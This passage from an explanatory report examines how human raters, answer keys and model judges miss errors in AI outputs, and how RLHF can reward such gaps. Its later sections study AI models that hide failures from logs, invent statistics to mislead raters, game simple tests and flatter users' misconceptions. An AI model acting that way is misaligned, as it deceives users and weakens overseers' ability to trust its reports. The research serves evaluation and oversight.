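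If two experts disagree about a phrase, one may have missed a real error or the other may have objected to something acceptable. The percentages in the table don't show which happened, because they measure agreement with particular experts. That agreement is the best available evidence of skill, but it isn't the same as finding every error. Any estimate of *t* and *f* based on a single expert's verdicts has the same weakness.

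In another experiment, Popov and colleagues showed experts ORBIT-MC's reports on passages they had already graded. The experts then made more error marks, up from 5.60 to 7.04 per passage, and lowered their average accuracy score from 76.6 to 72.3 out of 100. They may have recognised errors they had missed, or the reports may have persuaded them to object to good translations. Popov and colleagues had no independent verdicts to determine which explanation was right.

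ORBIT-MC's 82.0% is impressive because its marks matched an expert's about as often as another expert's did, so it did not reach that score by marking nearly everything. By contrast, a judge built on DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per passage, more than twice as many as an expert, and only 17.4% of its marks matched. Grading 10,000 passages cost about $1,720 with ORBIT-MC, compared with $48,920 for an expert and at least $6,500 for an assessor.

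Popov and colleagues developed the judge by comparing many designs on the same 600 translations, which could make the final version look better than it is. But the judge also did well on other languages. In English-to-German translations from 2023, it found 62.1% of the major errors a professional had marked, while a second human annotator found 48.7%. The gap was smaller from Chinese to English, where the judge found 68.0% and the second annotator 63.2%.

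Although ORBIT-MC found more errors, an expert was better at choosing between translations. ORBIT-MC picked the better of two, as judged by the experts' error marks, 69.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for another expert and 68.0% for assessors who saw both translations. A ranking depends on how serious the errors are and which system makes them, so a grader can find many errors and still rank the translations wrongly. For a company deciding which system to buy, the experts still had an advantage that the detection figures alone don't show.

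### Blind spots that models share

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, found a more serious weakness in model judges, which is their low agreement with human graders. It compared four models with human graders on translations from the 2023 and 2025 competitions and on web pages in 70 language pairs. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the results fell below it, whether they compared two people or people and models.

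English-to-Egyptian Arabic was an exception, because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Graders had instructions to score these translations zero. The human graders did so, and their agreement exceeded 0.90. All four models received the same instructions but consistently gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Agreement between models and humans was negative, meaning they disagreed more than chance would predict.

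Averaging the four models' scores would not have corrected this. The average would have been stable and seemed reliable, but it would have wrongly made a system that ignored the Egyptian dialect look excellent. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the models favour the variety that is more common in their training data. If so, other models trained on similar text might share this bias. The four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, were weaker than those in ORBIT-MC, so newer models may handle dialects better.

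Human graders sometimes did worse than their qualifications would have predicted. Two rounds of professional grading for English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai web pages agreed with each other at about chance level or worse. Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests that something had gone wrong in one of them. Almaghout and colleagues propose using models to flag suspicious rounds of human grading for someone to investigate. This seems sensible, because a model doesn't need to be right about every translation to help find a faulty round.

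Skilled graders are also scarce in many languages. For rare language pairs, Almaghout and colleagues' contractor hired linguists when professional graders were unavailable. Agreement on English-to-Maasai translations was very low among both people and models. In such languages, there may be no expert to check the sample that the correction formula needs.

### Grading in the 2026 competition

WMT (2026) planned to have people grade every system submitted to that year's competition, except obviously broken ones, and to show several translations of a passage together. In the past, the organisers sometimes used automatic scores to eliminate weak systems before human grading. Dropping that step matters because an automatic judge with a blind spot could eliminate a good system before anyone saw its translations.

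Zouhar and colleagues had tested this contrastive method in their English-to-Japanese experiment. Showing graders three translations together instead of one at a time cut the average grading time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per passage. The average difference between two graders' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. But the graders also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. They might have dropped some unjustified complaints or read less carefully. It is unclear which happened, because the experiment had no separate set of expert-checked errors for comparison.

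Contrastive grading also can't make up for a test that has become too easy. For *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere had people grade the same strong system on the 2024 and 2026 tests. In widely spoken languages, the 2024 test was nearly solved, while the 2026 test was harder. When real errors are rare, differences in automatic scores increasingly reflect a judge's preferences for certain words. The comparison is approximate because the graders and parts of the procedure changed between tests.

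Preferences of this kind may explain an odd result in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), in which a model judge ranked the competition's entries without seeing a reference translation. Human translators who had corrected a machine's draft received an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those who had worked from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected drafts may have been more polished. Or the judge may rank translations higher when they follow the structure of the original closely, as machine drafts tend to, and lower when they contain the freer choices that people make. The judge's scores alone can't separate these explanations.

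The competition also ranks automatic judges by how well their scores match people's. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.832 for its own judge, just ahead of the best official entry at 0.830. A difference this small would reveal little about which judge finds more errors, even if the human scores were perfect. When people miss errors, a judge loses credit for finding them. On English-to-Italian translations from 2025, ORBIT-MC found 78.5% of the major errors a human grader had marked, about twice as many as a second person did. But only 10.5% of its marks matched the grader's, and Popov and colleagues' scoring treated the rest as false alarms, including any that were real errors.

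## Votes, answer keys and model judges in specialist benchmarks

A translation competition can hire professional translators to read every entry. A benchmark that covers medicine, law and chemistry would need a different specialist for almost every question, and few organisations will pay for that each time a new model comes out. Most rely on votes from the public, answer keys that experts wrote in advance, or model judges (language models that grade other models' outputs).

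### How votes become ratings

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of unlabelled answers, and visitors can also declare a tie. It fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many one-on-one contests into a rating for each competitor. Ignoring ties, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is:

share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

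A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

The ratings measure which answers voters prefer, and these may not be the most accurate ones. Suppose model A gives more accurate medical answers than model B, but B's read better. Ten percent of voters can tell which answer is more accurate, and they vote for A. Of the remaining 90%, 40% vote for A. A then gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46% of the votes, which puts it about 28 rating points behind B. Collecting more votes would measure A's share more precisely but leave it behind B.

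LMArena adjusts its ratings for some of the features that voters reward. Its researchers added terms to the model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The log odds of a vote for A become:

(A's strength − B's strength) + *c* × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

Here *c* is the effect of length, which the model estimates from all the votes. If A wins 60% of its contests with B only because its answers are longer, the unadjusted method puts A about 70 points ahead. The adjusted method can attribute those points to length.

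When the researchers first tried this in 2024, length had a much larger effect than formatting. GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Developers still had an incentive to tune their models to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place with long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

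Style control can't remove the advantage of a fluent error. An answer can be the same length whether the dose it gives is right or wrong, and voters who can't tell the difference will keep splitting their votes. The adjustment may also take away deserved credit, since some answers are longer because they include something important.

### What voters can check

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, had experts recheck a sample of votes in 2024. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers. They agreed with the public 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. These rates are reassuring about ordinary questions, but the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models. Today's leading models are closer in quality, and their errors are harder to see.

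In late 2025, LMArena added a separate ranking for expert-level questions. The ranking selects for hard questions but doesn't check who is voting. Someone who asks about a rare drug interaction may be a pharmacist testing the models or a person who doesn't know the answer.

Length can also sway qualified voters. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used the same paired-comparison method with 149 practising American physicians. They matched each of 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work to graders in the relevant specialty. The physicians compared unlabelled answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialist tool for clinicians, and spent a median of about two minutes on each.

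Each of the four systems won more comparisons for accuracy than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two. Ratings for the quality of sources depended much less on length. A longer answer may contain more correct information, so this doesn't prove bias. But if length can sway specialists' ratings of accuracy, it probably sways public voters too. The physicians also often rated neither answer as more accurate, as in about 45% of the comparisons between Gemini and Claude.

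A vote also records only which answer someone preferred, not whether that answer was correct. If both answers to a tax question are wrong, one can still win.

### An answer key that reviewers did not have to check

An answer key avoids the problem of unqualified voters because an expert decides the right answer in advance. The results then depend on whether the key is right, and for very hard questions few people besides the question's author can tell.

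Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-documented case. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Contributors had to supply a short answer and a detailed solution with each question. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

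The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this filter. Each of these questions then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field, who suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final set.

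Many of the questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution fully. Reviewers mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, kept only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly.

The filter made this gap in the review more serious because it passed questions when the models' answers didn't match the key, whether the models or the key was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those passed. About 1,330 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 10%, would then have wrong keys. The filter would have multiplied the error rate by five before any reviewer saw the questions.

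The later grading could not catch a wrong key either, because a model judge, o3-mini, compared each answer with the key under instructions not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. These instructions keep grading consistent, but a model with the right answer loses the point whenever the key is wrong.

### The FutureHouse audit

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the official answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. It used a literature-searching AI agent and independent experts on 321 questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

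One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Calculations suggest that it would be solid at room temperature and more reactive than a noble gas should be. A reader who half remembers the periodic table would find the official answer clever and assume that a model naming a naturally occurring gas had missed the catch in the question.

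FutureHouse's result applies to the chemistry and biology questions, about 18% of the exam, and should not be extended to the mathematics questions, the largest group. Even when published papers contradict the answer key, the key isn't necessarily wrong, since papers can be mistaken. Still, errors could easily get through review, because reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

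Scale AI had already offered rewards to people who reported serious mistakes in the exam's questions or answers. The organisers had also recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. After the first round, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, a figure like this has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

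In reply to the audit, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reported a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if a single dissenting expert could flag a question. The two organizations argue that one reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases a reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

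That is a good reason to let authors respond before anyone discards a question. They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from the literature. Such a question may test real knowledge, but outsiders who can't check the answer also can't tell if it is wrong.

### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores only 1 − *e*. With 15.4% wrong, the ceiling would be 84.6%, and with 29% wrong, it would be 71%. These figures are rough because a disputed key is not always wrong. Wrong keys mattered less when the exam came out, because models scored below 10%. As scores approach the ceiling, wrong keys account for a growing share of a model's lost points, and small differences between leading models mean little.

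A model can score above the ceiling only by matching some of the key's wrong answers. It might make the same common mistake as the author, or it might have learned the answers in training, since most of the exam is public. In either case, the score would rise without any gain in knowledge.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. The smaller set is easier to check. If two experts each spent an hour on every question, it would take 2,000 hours, compared with 5,000 for the full exam. Keeping only questions on which strong models agree with the answer key would remove many that have wrong answers in the key, but it would also remove those on which the models make the same mistake.

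Making a benchmark public involves a similar trade-off. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or hidden answers, which models can't easily memorise. But outsiders have to trust the people who wrote a private key, whereas FutureHouse could audit HLE because its questions and answers were public.

### Judges that had the right diagnosis

A model judge can cheaply grade long answers that have no single correct form. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether such judges agree with specialists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, then had ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and model judges choose between pairs of answers. The model judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the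 psychologists 64%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Whether 68% agreement is good depends on how reliable the dietitians were. If they picked the better answer 85% of the time and their errors were unrelated to the judge's, the judge would have been right about 76% of the time. If both tended to favour the longer answer, their agreement would overstate the judge's accuracy.

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on answers that clinicians had already marked as failures. They prepared five versions of each of 40 rare medical cases, removing more of the important clues each time. Clinicians scored two models' answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including diagnostic accuracy and clarity of writing. The researchers then gave four model judges 142 answers that had scored 0.25 or lower. An answer passed if the judge gave it at least 0.75.

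| Judge | Failed answers it passed |
|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |

These are the rates at which the judges approved wrong answers, even though they had been given the correct diagnosis. In one case, a model's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along the gut. The clinicians gave the diagnosis zero, while the automated judges gave it full marks. The right diagnosis often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, which may be why the judges approved so many wrong answers.

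All four judges are small or old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make this mistake. The failed answers include any that scored low on one of the seven criteria, so some may have had faults other than a wrong diagnosis. The test included no good answers, so it can't show whether the judges would pass those more often. Still, the study shows that a judge given an answer key may not apply it.

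### Judges that prefer their own answers

Feng and colleagues gave much stronger model judges the same comparisons they had given their physicians. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude each judged the four systems' unlabelled answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ordered the other systems differently.

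Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Four systems make six pairs, so five criteria give 30. If the published averages cover all five criteria, they correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
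| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 showed strong self-preference, rating its own answers higher than the physicians did, who had ranked them last on every criterion. A judge that kept the physicians' order but moved GPT-5.5 from last place to first would reverse three of the six pairs and get a tau of zero. Self-preference alone can't push the average tau below zero, so GPT-5.5 must also have ranked the other systems differently from the physicians.

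A model may favour its own answers because the wording is close to what it would produce. Shared errors are a more basic problem. If a model gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false about a drug, it will probably rely on the same false information when it grades that answer. Another model may have learned it from the same sources. The four judges that gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic shared an error of this kind.

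Feng and colleagues' jury, which combined the judges, agreed with the physicians less than Gemini or Claude did alone. The judges' assessments also tended to show larger differences between systems than the physicians' did, so a very confident judge may have had too much influence on the result.

The physicians' ranking is an imperfect standard. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, they agreed about 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. They rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge could lose agreement just by putting those two in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and some of its low ratings may reflect the physicians' preference for longer answers. If so, GPT-5.5's judgments of its own answers may have been partly right.

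OpenEvidence also supplied the study's questions from its own platform and sent out the surveys, and just over half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts. It also came first on questions from HealthBench, an independent test, but by a smaller margin.

### Criteria written by experts

Asking judges easier questions can make them more reliable. In the earlier example, GPT-3 suggested that lung surgery might help a patient with air trapped under the skin. To decide whether this is good advice, a judge has to know medicine. If a doctor has written the criterion "says that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung", the judge only has to check whether the answer says this. A list of such criteria is called a rubric.

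OpenAI used this method for HealthBench, published in 2025. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written for them by 262 physicians. The criteria award points for what a good response should include and deduct points for harmful content. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on a subset of the criteria. On a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives at most about 0.5, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. In five of seven areas, it matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did.

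OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Professionals set the tasks and wrote rubrics for them, and other experts in the same occupation compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which is close to the rate Szymanski and colleagues found, though the two studies measured agreement differently. The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the grader had little room to do better.

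A rubric covers only what its author thought of, so an answer can meet every criterion and still include an invented drug interaction. Feng and colleagues prefer direct comparisons for this reason, and cite earlier research in which rubrics were considerably less accurate, especially in specialist fields.

Writing good criteria is also hard work for subject experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. The study covered only one small team, but a benchmark with tens of thousands of criteria needs a great deal of this work.

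### Disagreement as a warning

When no key or rubric exists, a second model can help decide which answers an expert should look at first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second read the answer. They measured how surprising the second model found each token, a word or piece of a word, given the question and the answer so far:

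surprise = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the second model gave to each token in the answer. For a one-token answer, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ *p*, so a probability of 50% gives a surprise of 2 and a probability of 1% gives 100. When one model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged a likely error without anyone having to supply the correct year, 1941.

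On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the second model's surprise at the first model's answers separated right from wrong with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much larger, since the AUC was 0.90 when Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from a different developer. Measuring the second model's surprise worked much better than asking it whether an answer was correct.

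The results varied by task. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, Llama-3-8B's own uncertainty predicted errors better than Qwen's surprise did, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.77. Gorbett and Jana used models with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and mostly tested short answers or school arithmetic. It is unclear how well the method would work on a long clinical answer, where averaging can hide a single wrong word. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two was more accurate, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation.

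An AUC of 0.73 is too low for a final verdict, but the measure can help decide which answers scarce experts check first. Someone auditing 2,500 answers could begin with those to which the second model assigned the lowest probability. They would also need to check a random sample of the rest, because if both models have learned the same false fact, the second will not assign it a low probability.

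## What training on uncheckable ratings rewards

When an annotator misses an error, the rating becomes training data, and the next model may make more errors of that kind. The increase depends on what the raters approve of and how strongly the training optimizes for it.

### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Developers then take three steps.

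1. People compare answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

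Many reward models use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula behind LMArena's ratings:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(B's score − A's score))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, annotators should prefer it about 73% of the time. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it learns what is good only from the annotators' choices. If they prefer a fluent mistranslation to an awkward but accurate translation, the reward model will tend to score the mistranslation higher.

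The penalty in the third step discourages the language model from moving to strange text that happens to score well. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The usual distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

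new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when training makes a bad habit more common. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows the direction in which the reward shifts the model.

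### How a persuasive error wins

When a model cannot answer a question, perhaps about a rare drug interaction, it can admit that it doesn't know, give a wrong answer plainly, or give a wrong answer with a persuasive argument. The numbers below are invented. The reward is the share of raters who approve of each response, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Share before training | Approved by | Share × exp(approval ÷ 0.1) | Share after training |
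|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits not knowing | 50% | 20% | 0.5 × e² = 3.7 | 7.1% |
| Plain error | 40% | 30% | 0.4 × e³ = 8.0 | 15.4% |
| Persuasive error | 10% | 60% | 0.1 × e⁶ = 40.3 | 77.5% |

Average approval rises from 28% to 53%, although the model gives no correct answers before or after training. Wrong answers rise from 50% of responses to 93%. The false approval rate also rises, from 36% to 55%. The raters react to each kind of response exactly as they did before, but they now see many more of the errors that fool them.

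Persuasive errors become common because raters approve of them more often than of the alternatives. This can happen even when the developer wants honest answers and the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

The result depends heavily on β. Persuasive errors would rise to only about 14% of responses with β at 1, but to 99% with β at 0.05. The result also depends on the raters. If they rejected every error and still approved 20% of the admissions, the same training with β at 0.1 would make the model more honest, raising admissions from 50% to 88%.

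The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit of arguing persuasively could therefore spread from questions the model can't answer to ones it can, or training on the ones it can answer might weaken the habit. The starting shares also matter, since Shapira and colleagues show that training changes little when the starting model almost always responds in the same way and there are few alternatives to promote.

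### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also miss errors because they don't see everything a system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in that case. In their theory, a rater sees some evidence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the work that seems best given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to the rater.

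In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. Suppose a rater gives 0 points for skipping an optional installation, −5 for failing openly, and −7 for hiding a failure (these values are invented). A log with no mention of the software could mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure, the blank log scores −7*p* on average, which is better than the −5 for an open failure whenever *p* is below 5/7, or about 71%. A rater who strongly disapproves of hidden errors can therefore still reward them by not being suspicious enough.

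Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an agent makes raters overestimate its work more than the best possible agent would, and its apparent performance improves. They call the opposite problem "overjustification", where an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. An agent might similarly fill the log with detail the user would rather not read.

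They also prove that, under three conditions, the trained agent must deceptively inflate its performance, overjustify it or both, compared with the best agent. The evidence has to follow deterministically from what the agent did, the best behaviour must not be the one that looks best, and training must settle on behaviour that looks best but isn't.

A developer who knew what raters believed when they saw each log could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, this correction produced the best behaviour three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. Sometimes the ratings lack the information the correction needs. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so no number of ratings of that log can show which behaviour the rater would prefer.

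The theory is about evidence raters can't see, but it extends fairly naturally to evidence they can't understand, such as a source sentence in a language they don't know.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder of the same size to write programs.

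For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

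The raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Correct judgements earned them more money.

| Training reward | Change in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
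|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, a relative increase of about 60% in each case. The paper's summary writes the percentage-point increases as percentages. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

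The raters don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540).

The trained models' errors differed from the untrained models'. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented figures for the economic benefits, and a rater wrote that the statistics indicated the answer was correct. The untrained model also invented evidence, but its evidence was more often nonsensical or irrelevant. One of the trained model's programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Its wrong programs also had more complicated structures, which made them harder to read and led raters to rely on their own simple tests.

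In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, probably because the reward depended only on the answer. Raters often said they were unsure. Since the training method was otherwise the same, these results suggest that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

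### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable.

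The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

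The repaired run is good evidence that the missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly. It is less clear why the reward had risen while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text, but when they removed the full passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, yet the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The newer model or the reasoning step may have been enough to prevent that, but they didn't have the computing budget to test the two separately.

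They also had no human raters. A model can get more questions right and still become more persuasive about those it gets wrong, so the rise to 72% doesn't measure the false approval rate on the remaining 28%. They didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward either, although its reward model lacked the same passages.

In a reply to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended their design, arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that common training software also shortens them. They had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article, and they cited earlier research that withheld passages from judges. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people might disagree about what counts as unintended.

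The second argument has some merit because annotators often rate work they can't check. But the original paper didn't mention that the reward models lacked the passages, and judges in the earlier research had other help, such as quotations checked against the text. The first argument is weaker. A company may have to shorten its texts, but a developer who noticed that this had made nearly nine in ten questions unanswerable would probably fix the data.

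These faults make the reading experiment closely resemble the invented example of questions that a model cannot answer. The model seldom had the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check the answer, so training favoured persuasion. The experiment is still good evidence that this combination can produce errors that fool real people, even when they have the passage in front of them, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where models usually have the information they need for many of the questions.

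The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with these faults fixed and human raters judging the programs. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

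### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

An answer can win approval by agreeing with the user, just as it can by arguing persuasively. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer is a fluent error that is especially hard to notice, because it repeats something the user already believes.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. They also tended to prefer more truthful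 answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

They then tested harder cases by generating a persuasive answer that agreed with each of 266 common misconceptions and comparing it with truthful answers. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still did the reverse 45% of the time.

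Crowd workers showed a similar weakness. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The experiment assumed they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they had no internet access to check the claims. Sharma and colleagues had also selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible. The percentages therefore indicate how raters handle very persuasive errors, not how often they make mistakes in ordinary annotation.

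Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model, but using that model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds tested. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a more recent study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that annotators' general preference for agreement is weak. The researchers separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three collections of human preferences. They used a language model to grade the answers, and its verdicts matched people's on about 92% of the items they checked. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

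| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
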